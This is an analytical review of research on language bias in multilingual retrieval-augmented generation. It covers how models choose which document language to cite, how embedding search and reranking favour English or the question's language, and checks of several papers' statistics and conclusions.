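In every language, more than half of the gap remains when no competing document is in English. This is better evidence that models have trouble matching an English sentence to a document in another language than that the preference for English persists, which is how *Linguistic Nepotism* presents it. The last column measures source-language bias more closely, but it may also partly reflect weak comprehension, since a model that cannot understand the Swahili document may cite an English one that seems to fit.

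Shared wording could also contribute. Because o3 wrote the sentences from the English documents, it probably reused some of their words, and a model can recognize the right English document by those words but not its translation. The researchers checked whether documents in some languages were closer in meaning to the question and found no significant difference for English questions, but they did not compare the documents with the sentences. Rewording the sentences before the test would show how much shared wording matters.

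Poor translation is another possible explanation. The researchers tested it with software that estimates translation quality without a reference translation, and the results were mixed. Within each language, translation quality had almost no correlation with whether the model cited a document correctly (between −0.08 and 0.04 in all 48 cases). Bengali translations scored higher than Arabic ones (0.559 against 0.511), but Bengali had the larger gap. In a second dataset, made of Wikipedia passages, the translations scored much higher on average (0.727 against 0.541), yet the average gap for Swahili was still about 24 points.

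The paper also tested a second translation system, TowerInstruct 7B. It describes TowerInstruct as the stronger system, but TowerInstruct's document translations scored lower than Google's in six of the eight languages. Its Arabic score was only 0.311, and Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy with Arabic documents fell from 67.3% to 21.1%. A bad enough translation can therefore make a model appear to strongly prefer English. Google's translations were probably good enough to avoid this, since better ones did not shrink the gap.

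### When the model settles on a citation

The researchers checked whether a model favours an English document in its early layers and corrects this in later ones. They read off the most probable next token at each layer, much as Wang and colleagues had done with Llama 2.

In Llama-3.1-8B, no document numbers appeared in the first 17 of 32 layers. Right and wrong numbers both began to appear around layers 18 to 20 and peaked at layer 22. After that, wrong numbers stayed level while right ones increased, mostly by replacing tokens that were not document numbers. The researchers conclude that the model does not start with an English document and then switch, and that it rarely abandons a wrong choice.

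The first conclusion fits the counts well, because wrong numbers never dominated and then gave way to right ones. The second is less certain, because the total could stay level while some sentences changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The pattern also varied between models. In Qwen-3 14B, right numbers became common only in the last three of its 40 layers, and in Aya 23, wrong numbers generally outnumbered right ones.

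### Questions in other languages

Every question so far has been in English, which gave English documents the advantage of matching the question's language. The researchers also translated the questions into the eight other languages and had o3 write new reports in each language from the translated documents. They then tested four arrangements, with the supporting document and the remaining documents each in English or the question's language.

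In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when only the supporting document was in the question language and the rest were in English (one of the 28 was a tie). If the arrangement made no difference, this would happen in about 12. Llama-3.3-70B followed this pattern only in French and Bengali, and in the other six languages it did best when the supporting document was in English. The differences were small. For Spanish questions, for example, its four scores ranged from 87.5% to 88.6%.

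The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much each preference contributes. Let q be the advantage of a document in the question language, and e the advantage of an English one. When the question was in English, translating the supporting document out of English lost both advantages and cost an average of 13.1 points. When the question was in another language, translating the document into that language gained q and lost e, and accuracy rose by an average of 3.0 points. So

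q + e = 13.1

q − e = 3.0

which gives q ≈ 8 and e ≈ 5. The estimate assumes that the advantages simply add up, and that the two sets of sentences are equally hard. Here e also includes anything that makes English documents easier to use, such as better comprehension. Still, it suggests that citations have the same two influences as plain answers, with the question language being the stronger one on average.

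Another check used questions and Wikipedia passages originally written in each of the eight languages, along with machine-translated English versions. In all 48 combinations, models cited the supporting document more accurately when it was in the question language than when it was in English. Gemma-3 27B, for example, was right for 85.1% of the Bengali sentences when the document was in Bengali and 64.9% when it was in English. The English versions may have been at a disadvantage because they were translations. But translation cannot be the whole explanation, because the question language also usually had the advantage in the main test, where the English documents were the originals.

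### A relevant document against an irrelevant one

In those experiments, all the documents were relevant to the question. Real searches also return pages that are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. In a further test, a model was asked how long the Omo River is. A passage supplied in Korean gives the length as 760 kilometres. The model instead cited an English passage that describes the rivers that join to form the Omo but does not give its length.

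The test used 231 English questions, each with one relevant and one irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The table averages the results over the six models and eight languages.

| Relevant passage | Irrelevant passage | Citation accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | English | 89.8% |
| Other language | English | 86.2% |
| English | Other language | 93.9% |

Translating the relevant passage lowered accuracy in 41 of the 48 combinations, although the paper's text calls the drop consistent. Translating the irrelevant passage raised accuracy in 47 and left it unchanged in one. Failure to understand the relevant passage is a weaker explanation for this second result, because that passage stayed in English.

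The paper's results do not support its conclusion that language influences citations more than relevance does. When the relevant passage was in another language and the irrelevant one was in English, the models still cited the relevant one 86% of the time. For most models, language changed which passage they cited in only a small share of cases. The worst result was for Aya 23 with Swahili, where accuracy fell from 73.6% to 56.7%.

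For non-English questions, accuracy was generally lowest when the relevant passage was in English and the irrelevant one was in the question language. The effect was clearest in Bengali and Swahili. A user who asks in Swahili may therefore get a citation to a Swahili page that does not contain the answer, even though an English page does.

### Using a foreign passage among distractors

A model can take the right fact from one document even if it would cite another. In *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025) measured how well four small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, use a correct passage in a language other than the question's. They also added distractors, which are passages on a related subject that do not contain the answer.

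The table averages the four models' accuracy on open questions in 24 languages and multiple-choice questions in 42. An answer to an open question counts as right even if the model wrote it in the wrong language.

| Passages supplied | Open questions | Multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.9% | 49.2% |
| One correct, in the question language | 67.4% | 56.2% |
| One correct, in another language | 64.8% | 55.9% |
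| One correct, in another language, and three distractors in the question language | 47.4% | 52.9% |
| One correct, in another language, and three distractors in other languages | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| Three correct, in other languages | 73.6% | 58.2% |
| Three correct, in other languages, and one distractor in the question language | 66.7% | 57.1% |

On open questions, three distractors removed most of the benefit of a correct foreign-language passage. Distractors in the question language did slightly more harm, but the difference was less than 2 points, consistent with the small effect in the citation test. Three correct foreign-language passages helped more than a single correct passage in the question language, so a search that leaves out foreign-language documents can make answers worse.

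Qi and colleagues conclude that models understand passages in other languages well and struggle mainly to write the answer in the right language. Their best evidence is the multiple-choice test, where the model only has to write a letter. On that test, a correct passage in another language helped almost as much as one in the language of the question.

They also tested identical passages translated into 12 languages, and the passage's language seemed to matter much more. Qwen2.5-7B gave the expected answer 70.8% of the time when the passage was in the same language as the question and 37.7% when it was not. But the researchers read 40 of the answers that Aya-Expanse-8B had apparently got wrong with passages in another language, and most were correct but worded slightly differently. In one Spanish answer, the model used "idioma" for "language" where the expected answer had "lengua".

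This seems to conflict with the trouble models had citing Swahili documents, but the tasks differ. Finding a river's length in a passage may be easier than deciding which of several relevant documents supports a particular sentence. The multiple-choice test is also not very sensitive, since even a correct passage in the question language raised accuracy by only 7 points. It may also have included few passages in low-resource languages, since the researchers found correct passages in English for 2,588 of the 4,136 questions but in Swahili for only 923. The results are good evidence that models can use foreign passages in general, but weaker evidence that they can use Swahili ones.

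### Citations in working products

Two audits from 2026 recorded what commercial products cite. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview three questions about mental health in seven languages. Answers averaged 12.3 citations in English and 9.2 in the other languages. ChatGPT averaged 17.5 citations in English but 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, and a third of its Twi answers had none. Perplexity cited about the same number of sources in every language.

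Many of the citations led to pages in a language other than the user's. Nguyen and colleagues estimate from web addresses that 46% of citations for Spanish questions and 38% for Twi questions went to a page in that language or to a national website associated with it. Three questions are too few for precise comparisons, but in this setting the citations clearly matched the question language less closely than GPT-5.5's did in Waldo.

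Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about the day's BBC reports in six languages. For Hindi questions, the most cited website was English Wikipedia, with 3.1% of citations. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the Guardian together received 5.4% of citations, while RBC, the most cited Russian-language outlet, received 2.2%. These rankings somewhat exaggerate the dominance of English, because Wikipedia is a single large site, while citations to Hindi or Russian news are divided among many outlets.

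Citing an English source can also change the answer. BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, whereas English sources gave 10–12%, and chatbots answered the Hindi question with the English figure. Suzgun and colleagues attribute such errors mainly to the search, because the chatbots nearly always answered correctly when they found the right source. But both audits recorded only the sources the products cited, so when a Hindi article is missing from the citations, the search may not have found it, or the model may have had it and cited something else.

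## Which languages the search stage lets through

A model cannot repeat or cite an article that the search never retrieved. To test the search alone, researchers run questions against a collection of documents in several languages and record which ones come back.

### How language enters the similarity score

The search ranks documents by the cosine between their vectors and the question's vector. Ideally, a text and its translation would have the same vector, but embedding models also encode the language a text is in. As a simplification, suppose each vector is the sum of a part m for meaning and a part v for language, and that the two parts point in unrelated directions. The products of meaning with language are then close to zero, which leaves

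q · d ≈ m_q · m_d + v_q · v_d

The second term is largest when the question and document are in the same language. A document on the wrong subject can therefore outrank the right one if it is in the question's language and the difference in meaning is small enough.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, found that a search model can rank irrelevant passages in the question's language above correct passages in other languages. Their collection held 488 passages in ten languages each, so every question had ten correct passages, one per language. For Chinese questions, the top twenty results from the embedding model multilingual-e5-large contained an average of 17.0 irrelevant Chinese passages, 0.4 irrelevant passages in other languages, and only 2.6 of the ten correct passages. For English questions, the top twenty contained an average of 7.2 correct passages.

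Other embedding models do much better. *SHIFT* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with fourteen languages, counting only correct passages in languages other than the question's. For Chinese questions, multilingual-e5-large ranked 20% of these passages in its top twenty, while bge-m3, another widely used model, ranked 81% there.

Their remedy is to subtract the language part. From 533,000 English passages and their translations, they calculate the average offset for each language L:

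V_L = average of (vector of the translation − vector of the English original)

They then replace each stored vector z with z − αV_L, where α sets the strength of the correction. For Chinese questions, they calculate the offsets from Chinese instead. This raised the figure for multilingual-e5-large from 20% to 80%, but bge-m3 gained only half a point. Jang and colleagues chose the best α for each model using the same benchmarks on which they report results, although every value they tried was better than no correction.

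Kim and colleagues instead train a small network to rewrite each vector as a set of features, and switch off the features that are active in almost every text of a language, whatever its subject. With this change, multilingual-e5-large found 6.8 of the ten correct passages for Chinese questions instead of 2.6, but for Russian questions it improved only from 1.8 to 2.0.

### The search half of *Faux Polyglot*

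Sharma and colleagues found the same preference earlier, in eight embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Voyage. They searched their documents about the fictional festival and war with 43 questions in five languages. On average, 68% of the top ten documents were in the question's language.

Documents in the question's language scored 1.03 standard deviations above the average, and the others scored 0.25 below it. Since all the scores must average to zero, documents in the question's language made up about 0.25 / (1.03 + 0.25) = 20% of the collection. A search that ignored language would have given them about two of the ten places instead of nearly seven. The type of question made no difference, unlike in the answer-writing test.

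The foreign language that ranked next varied by model. For German, Chinese and Hindi questions, OpenAI's embedding-3 models favoured English documents, while its older ada-002 favoured Arabic ones. Voyage-2 favoured Arabic documents for questions in all four other languages. Sharma and colleagues count Arabic as lower-resource, so these results do not fit a general preference for languages with more text.

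### What reranking adds

A reranker reads the question and a document together, so it could in principle correct the first search. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *All Languages Matter* with about 2,700 questions from MKQA, a set of English questions translated into many languages. For each question, bge-m3 retrieved fifty passages from Wikipedia in thirteen languages, and a reranker kept five. More than 70% of the kept passages were in English or the question's language according to the paper's introduction, but around 60% according to its results section.

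Either share is higher than before reranking. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists what bge-m3 retrieved for the same questions. On average, about 45% of the fifty passages were in English or the question's language. Some of the increase may be legitimate, if the most relevant passages are in those languages.

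To estimate how much the reranker lowers answer quality, Wang and colleagues divided the fifty passages by language, kept the best five in each, had the model write a separate answer from each group, and counted only the best answer. They scored each answer by the share of the reference answer's three-character sequences it contained. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 48.9% with the ordinary reranker and 63.6% with this method. For a question about who plays the blue lady in *The Fifth Element*, for example, the ordinary reranker had ranked five uninformative passages in the question's language first and the decisive passage tenth.

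The 14.7-point gap overstates the effect of language bias, because the model gets several attempts and the researchers pick the best one by comparing it with the reference. For example, a model with a 10% chance of success on each of five independent attempts succeeds at least once 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time. Grouping the passages randomly instead of by language would show how much of the gap comes from repeated attempts.

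Their remedy, LAURA, trains the reranker to favor passages that help models answer correctly. Four models answer each training question from one passage at a time, with up to five candidates from each language. Passages with an average score above 80% become the positive examples, which the reranker learns to rank above the rest. LAURA raised Llama's answer score from 48.9% to 49.9% with one reranker and from 47.1% to 49.2% with another. Training the first reranker on its own top choices produced no gain, so the selection of examples matters. But the improvement is at most about a tenth of the estimated gap.

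### How Park and Lee measured a preference for English

Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, measured how far documents rise in the ranking after translation. Suppose three foreign documents rank 3rd, 6th and 10th. They could rise by at most 2 + 5 + 9 = 16 places. If translation moves them to 1st, 4th and 6th, they rise by 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 places, which is half the maximum and gives a score of 50. Park and Lee translated the documents into each of eight languages and compared the scores.

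With bge-m3, English scored higher than the question's own language for all seven non-English question languages. For Portuguese questions, English scored 46.6 and Portuguese 39.2. For Chinese and Japanese questions, English led by less than half a point.

The scale is easy to misread because the measure counts documents that rise and ignores those that fall. If N documents simply change places at random, the expected score is

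100 × (N + 1) / (3N)

which is 34 for a list of fifty. Most of the scores for languages other than English and the question's own were between 33 and 39, so they are weak evidence of any preference.

Translation quality may also matter. Park and Lee repeated the test on 100 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the translator. Korean now scored higher than English for Korean questions, 47.2 to 42.6, and Chinese scored slightly higher than English for Chinese questions. English stayed ahead for French and Spanish questions. The repeat also used shorter lists, so the translator may not be the only reason for the change.

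### Where the correct passages are

Park and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, argue that search seems to favor English mainly because the evidence is in English. MKQA's questions overlap with a dataset that records which Wikipedia page answers each one. Counting 2,827 questions once in each of thirteen languages gives 36,751 cases. English Wikipedia had the correct page in 26,934 of them, or 73%, while German, Japanese, Korean and Chinese Wikipedia each had it in less than 1.5%.

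The figures describe the benchmark more than Wikipedia. The recorded pages all came from English Wikipedia, and the researchers looked for counterparts in other languages by following links between editions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a missing link lowers the count and that a page in another language may still answer the question. But their main objection holds: a search that returns many English passages on this benchmark may just be finding the recorded answers.

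A simple check is to compare each language's share of the retrieved passages with its share of the collection, using the published counts. English made up 19% of the collection.

| Question language | Own-language share of collection | Own-language share of results | Ratio | English share of results | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean | 1.2% | 17.4% | 14 | 23.1% | 1.2 |
| Arabic | 2.5% | 15.3% | 6.1 | 24.9% | 1.3 |
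| Chinese | 8.4% | 23.2% | 2.8 | 24.7% | 1.3 |
| French | 9.9% | 21.4% | 2.2 | 29.9% | 1.6 |
| Japanese | 20.5% | 22.6% | 1.1 | 24.6% | 1.3 |
| Thai | 2.8% | 3.1% | 1.1 | 32.4% | 1.7 |

English supplies the most passages in every row, but it is only slightly overrepresented. Korean is overrepresented fourteenfold for Korean questions. Japanese and Thai have almost no such advantage for questions in those languages, so own-language preference varies widely even within one embedding model. These ratios do not account for relevance, which the regression is meant to add.

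### The regression step by step

Park and colleagues start with the earlier paper's score for each combination of question language and document language, 64 in all. They then predict each score from circumstances that might raise it without any preference:

predicted score = β₀ + β₁ log(share of retrieved passages) + β₂ log(size of collection) + β₃ log(passage length) + β₄ log(share of correct pages) + β₅ log(share of questions about that language's region) + β₆ × (1 if the languages match, otherwise 0)

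Ridge regression chooses the coefficients β. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large coefficients, which keeps the estimates stable when predictors overlap. The researchers treat what the prediction misses as the genuine preference and add back the average score μ to keep the numbers on a familiar scale:

corrected score = raw score − predicted score + μ

They run this separately for three embedding models and average the results. The next table averages their published scores over the seven non-English question languages. The Japanese and Chinese rows leave out questions in the same language as the documents.

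| Language of the documents | Raw score | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question's own | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| English | 46.4 | 39.7 |
| Japanese | 35.4 | 40.8 |
| Chinese | 34.6 | 40.9 |

After the correction, the question's own language replaces English as the most preferred language on average. The paper concludes that the strongest preference is consistently for the question's language, but this is true of only four of the eight question languages: English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese. English still leads for French, Italian and Spanish questions, and Japanese narrowly leads for Korean ones.

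Some of the corrected scores are hard to believe. Spanish and Portuguese had similar raw scores for their own documents, 41.3 and 39.8, but the correction lowers Spanish to 38.2 and raises Portuguese to 46.1. It also puts Chinese and Japanese documents ahead of English ones. Park and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to the large amount of Chinese in the embedding models' training data.

### What the regression cannot establish

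One of the regression's predictors is the share of retrieved passages in each language, which is a result of the search's preferences. If an embedding model really did favour English, it would retrieve more English passages, and the regression would subtract the effect of that higher share as if the model had not caused it. The correction could therefore remove a real preference for English along with a false one.

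The predictor for matching languages causes a similar problem, because it is meant to absorb any general advantage of own-language documents, which is the preference the paper says remains. English is also unusual on several predictors at once, and there are only eight document languages, so the data cannot reliably show which predictor explains its high scores.

Park and colleagues support the method by reporting that the scores' correlation with the share of retrieved passages fell from 0.99 to about 0.14. Regression produces a drop like this automatically, since it subtracts whatever the predictors explain. In a more informative check, they moved the correct answers from Korean to English in steps, which should barely affect a score that measures only preference. The correction reduced the score's standard deviation across these steps only from 3.27 to 3.02.

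Parallel passages give better evidence because the same answer is available in every language. *MLAIRE* tests search models this way and finds that bge-m3 ranked the version in the question's language above eleven translations for 64% of questions, compared with 8% by chance. This is evidence, independent of the regression, that search favours the question's language. Whether search also favours English seems to depend on the embedding model, as in Sharma and colleagues' results.

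The dispute concerns only search. Östling and Kurfalı's swap experiment and the citation test in *Linguistic Nepotism* hold the evidence equal, so uneven supply cannot explain the preferences they found. A preference for one language in search also does not reliably carry over to citation. Ki and colleagues used the internal vectors of three open-weight models to calculate how similar questions were to articles, and this similarity did not reliably predict which article a model cited.

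### Combining two languages in one query

A common way to improve multilingual search is to translate the question into English first. DELTA, a method from Park and colleagues, instead combines the English translation and the original question in one query, together with likely article titles, alternative names and a short note about the place concerned. It repeats the original wording when a language model classifies the question as being about a particular region.

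For a Korean question about when South Korea last hosted the Olympics, the search query contained the Korean wording three times and the English translation once. The top passage described the Games held in Korea, and the model correctly answered 2018. When the query contained only the English translation, the top passage was about Korean teams at the Olympics, and the model answered 1988.

The table shows average answer scores for the seven non-English languages tested, using the same measure as Wang and colleagues.

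| Model | Original question | English translation | DELTA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 48.6% | 58.8% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.7% | 52.8% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 43.3% | 55.3% | 58.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from adding English, which is unsurprising when the recorded answers are in English Wikipedia. DELTA adds another 3 to 4 points, but on English questions it lowers Qwen3-235B's score from 70.1% to 63.9%.

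Better search probably explains only part of the gains. When the researchers kept the retrieved passages fixed and gave the extra wording only to the answering model, the average score still rose from 63.1% to 72.9%. Some of the gain could also come from easier scoring, if DELTA's answers were in English and the researchers compared them with English references. The paper is inconsistent about whether models answered in English or in the question's language. Easier scoring would fit the results with Qwen3-235B, where DELTA's scores in the seven languages are within a point of each other, while scores for the original questions range from 38% to 64%.

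Regional wording can also change what a question seems to mean. When the question was who was president during the Korean War, DELTA searched for South Korea's president and the model answered Syngman Rhee. The benchmark's reference answer was Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower, which depends on an equally regional reading of the question.

### When own-language results are what users want

The same four researchers wrote *SHIFT* and *MLAIRE*. *SHIFT* treats a preference for the question's language as a bias to remove, while *MLAIRE* treats it as partly useful. *MLAIRE*'s ranking measure assigns 7 to a correct passage in the question's language, 3 to a translation of that passage and 0 to an irrelevant passage, and gives less credit to passages ranked lower.

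The researchers tested 33 search models. The table shows results for five of them on a collection in which every passage appears in twelve languages. Ranking quality gives equal credit to a correct passage in any language, and the last column shows how often the version in the query's language ranked above its translations.

| Search model | Ranking quality (maximum 100) | Own-language version first |
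| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 92.4 | 76% |
| bge-m3 | 88.1 | 64% |
| multilingual-e5-large | 69.9 | 99.9% |
| LaBSE | 64.7 | 24% |
| BM25 | 23.3 | 99% |

BM25 matches words instead of vectors, so it favours documents in the question's language. On a larger collection with 122 language versions, it ranked the own-language version ahead of the translations for 90% of questions, but its top result was an irrelevant passage in the question's language 44% of the time. A search model that often ranks the own-language version first may therefore be bad at recognising the same content in other languages.

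The best models also do not consistently favour English. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the English version first for only 53% of English questions, but ranked the Greek version first for 97% of Greek questions. The researchers suggest that training explains some of the differences between models, because the Qwen3 models were trained on questions paired with passages in other languages, and the multilingual-e5 models on pairs in the same language. They did not test this by retraining a model.

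*MLAIRE* cautions against using the own-language rate as a goal by itself, since bilingual users may be equally well served by a foreign document.

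## Why one language wins over another

Every model in the swap experiment received both statements, so the results cannot be explained by a search keeping a document from a model. Other possible explanations include the amount of training text, script, poor comprehension, position, the spelling of names and a tendency of models to process text in a partly English form. These explanations predict that different languages will lose, and in different tests.

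### The amount of training text

Models do not consistently favour the languages they saw most in training. Takase and Honda estimate that Qwen 3's training text contains twice as much Russian as German, but in Östling and Kurfalı's longest haystacks, Qwen3-4B chose German over Russian 48 times and never chose Russian over German. English is estimated to make up over 90% of Llama 3.1's training text, but Llama-3.1-8B chose Turkish over English 25 times and English over Turkish only 5 times.

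The amount of training text also cannot explain why some models shift from English towards Chinese as the input gets longer, since their training data stays the same.

The amount of text in a language explains a model's ability in that language better than it explains the model's preference for it. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) tested twelve models that match images with captions in 14 languages. Each of the 953 examples has two images that differ in one detail, such as whether a man is feeding an elephant or a giraffe, and a caption for each. When all the captions were in one language, accuracy had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the amount of web text in that language.

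The researchers then paired a correct caption in one language with a wrong one in another. For each language, the table shows how many more errors the models made in its favour than against it, per 100 examples, averaged over the 13 opposing languages.

| Language | Web text (GB) | Net errors in its favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | – | +9 |
| Russian | 6,400 | +3 |
| German | about 1,650 | +1 |
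| Japanese | about 1,650 | +1 |
| Hindi | 130 | +3 |
| Slovak | 92 | −6 |
| Azerbaijani | 29 | −19 |

English did best, and Azerbaijani, which has the least text, did worst. But Hindi did as well as Russian with about a fiftieth as much text. Too little training text may hurt a language, but adding more once there is enough does not seem to help.

### Script, tokens and position

Östling and Kurfalı reject the explanation that models favour the Latin alphabet. If they did, both Russian and Chinese would lose in the swap experiment, but Chinese does well. In the caption test, Gemma 3 did disfavour Arabic, Japanese, Ukrainian, Greek and Hindi, which all use non-Latin scripts. But Manea and colleagues do not list Russian, which uses Cyrillic, as Ukrainian does. The link between script and stored names in CLEAR concerns which facts a model knows, so it doesn't show that models reject documents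 in other scripts.

Some scripts also need more tokens for the same content, which might make a text harder for a model to use. Qwen's tokenizers split the Greek and Hindi captions into 2.8 times as many tokens as the English ones. Even so, Qwen 3 correctly matched 70.5% of the Greek examples and 69.5% of the Hindi ones, compared with 72.3% of the English ones.

Position alone cannot make the same language win twice, because swapping the languages leaves the articles in the same order. The direction of position bias is also uncertain. Kurfalı and Östling report a bias towards later statements in their English-only experiment, but according to Kurfalı's slides, no such rule holds for every model.

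### How well the models read each language

Kurfalı concludes from the single-language check that capability and bias are separable, since models can find a name in Russian text when nothing competes with it. Results from the shortest haystacks support this even for some weak models. When both conflicting statements were in the same language, Mistral-NeMo gave neither name in only 16 of its 600 answers. Even if all 16 were in Russian, it still found a name in 104 of 120 Russian attempts (87%). But in bilingual haystacks of the same length, Russian won only 8 of its 305 decisive pairs.

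But finding a name with no competition is an easy task. Suppose a Russian statement gives its name a support of r, an English one gives its name a support of e, and the model needs at least t to answer at all. Then

the model finds the Russian name on its own if r > t

the Russian name beats the English one if r > e

With r = 3, e = 4 and t = 1, the model always finds the Russian name in Russian text and always rejects it when there is an English rival. The model understands Russian well enough to pass the check, but it chooses the English name in every conflict because it understands Russian slightly less well than English.

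*Linguistic Nepotism* provides some evidence for such differences. In its experiments, models gave the right document number a higher probability when the supporting document was in English. The single-language check cannot detect such differences because it only records whether the model found the name.

The caption test suggests that comprehension is not the whole explanation either. Gemma 3 had the strongest preference for English captions, and favoured them over captions in Ukrainian, Greek and Arabic. But it matched 56.9% of the English examples correctly, compared with 59.4% in Ukrainian, 58.7% in Greek and 58.1% in Arabic. These differences are within the margin of error, but they give no sign that it understood English better. The English instructions might have contributed to the preference, although instructions in French produced similar patterns.

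Manea and colleagues also compare Gemma 3 with Qwen 3, which had almost no language bias. Gemma 3 averaged 55.1% in their results and Qwen 3 averaged 67.2%, although they describe the two as similarly accurate. Some of Gemma 3's bias may therefore come from greater uncertainty about which caption is right.

Language mattered most when the captions were hard to tell apart. The researchers counted 161 cases in which a model preferred the wrong English caption for an example that depended on the difference between "small" and "tiny", compared with 13 for the elephant and the giraffe. When they paired captions at random, so that the wrong one described an unrelated scene, the models made few errors. This fits the algebra of the swap experiment, where language decides the answer only when the other influences are weaker.

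### Tests without rival sources

Trusting a language in the everyday sense would mean treating a text as better evidence because it is written in that language. If language has similar effects when there are no competing sources, trust is a less likely explanation.

Language models often judge other models' answers. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) gave four of these judges 419 instructions, each with two answers, one of which followed it better. Yin then had GPT-4.1 Mini translate everything into Chinese, including the mistakes in the answers, and repeated the test. In a separate test, the judges compared a good English answer with its own Chinese translation, so the correct verdict was a tie.

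| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Verdicts changed | Translation test: tie | Translation test: Chinese wins | Translation test: English wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% | 82.3% | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% | 92.6% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
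| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% | 95.6% | 3.7% | 0.7% |

The judges were more accurate in English, but when they did not call a tie, they chose the Chinese version of an answer more often than the English one. All the Chinese answers were machine translations, so this may reflect the preference for machine-translated text that Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

Changing the language changed 11% to 14% of the verdicts, but some of these changes were improvements. For GPT-4.1 Mini, 14.1% of verdicts changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the share of right verdicts fell by 6.2 points. If a is the share that became wrong and b the share that became right,

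a + b = 14.1

a − b = 6.2

so a ≈ 10.2 and b ≈ 3.9. More than a quarter of these changes were corrections. Swapping the order of the two answers was almost as disruptive. It changed 13.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts in English and 9.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. Many verdicts were probably so close that almost any change to the input could reverse them.

The translation test also allows a tie, but the swap experiment requires a single name, so a model has to pick one even if it rates two statements equally.

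Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, removed the competition altogether. Five models judged correct reference answers one at a time, with the same material in several languages. The researchers measured agreement between languages with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is how often two languages get the same verdict, and P_e is how often they would agree by chance, given how common each verdict is. Fu and Liu report an average κ of about 0.3, but their published scores average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

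A low κ does not always mean frequent disagreement. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a κ of 0.14. Chance agreement was already 95.4%, so P was

0.954 + 0.14 × (1 − 0.954) ≈ 0.96

The verdicts in any two languages therefore agreed about 96% of the time. When GPT-4o judged summaries, it had the highest κ in the study, 0.54, but the same calculation gives an agreement of only 79% between languages, even though the model saw no competing text. Fu and Liu's conclusion that judges are inconsistent is much better supported for summaries than for these questions.

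### Fact-checking with one article

A fact-checking experiment comes closer to testing trust, because the model has to decide whether an article refutes a claim. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave two small models 190 claims in each of four languages. Each claim came with an article by professional fact-checkers, from which GPT-4o-mini had removed the sentences stating the verdict. Shah also machine-translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English.

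| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

No English article appeared alongside the Greek and Romanian ones, so a preference for English sources cannot explain the low scores. Poor comprehension is a more likely explanation. Script is an unlikely cause, because Romanian uses the Latin alphabet and scored lower than Greek.

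The claims differ between languages, and some sets may be harder than others. The gains from translation are better evidence because the claims stay the same. But they do not isolate the effect of the articles' language, because the paper describes translating the claims and does not make clear whether Shah also translated the articles.

According to the paper, the scores cover only claims labelled "refuted", but they seem to include other claims too. German has 109 claims with that label, and no whole number out of 109 gives 70.5%, whereas 134 out of all 190 German claims does. Shah says that the scores largely reflect how often a model answered "refuted".

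Shah also altered details in the most relevant sentences of the articles. With the most severe alterations, Llama's score in English fell from 80.0% to 16.8%, so the model depended heavily on what the English article said and did not accept it just because it was in English. At that score, English can lead Romanian by at most 16.8 points, compared with 62 points for the unaltered articles. Shah's conclusion that the gap between high- and low-resource languages widens as the evidence gets worse therefore cannot hold here.

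### The puzzle of Russian

Training text, script and the ability to find a name don't explain why Russian does so badly in the swap experiment. The result also seems specific to that experiment. In the caption test, Russian did slightly better than German. In the citation experiment, the drop in accuracy relative to English documents was about the same for Russian, French and Chinese documents.

Both text experiments included Llama-3.1-8B and asked it questions in English. It cited Russian documents correctly 62.1% of the time and Chinese ones 59.9% of the time. In the longest haystacks of the swap experiment, Russian won 2% of its decisive pairs and Chinese won 78%. A general bias against Russian text should have lowered the model's citation accuracy on Russian documents too.

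In the citation experiment, the model only writes a document number. In the swap experiment, it has to match the name of a company or band in the question to the same name in an article and then write a person's name, so the spelling of those names could matter.

In the Chinese text, the names stay in Latin letters. Östling and Kurfalı say that the Russian text uses Cyrillic but do not print any of it. Russian writers usually spell foreign names in Cyrillic, and if the experiment did too, the name in an English question would match the spelling in every article except the Russian ones. The model would also have to convert a Russian answer into Latin letters, while it could copy the names in the other articles directly.

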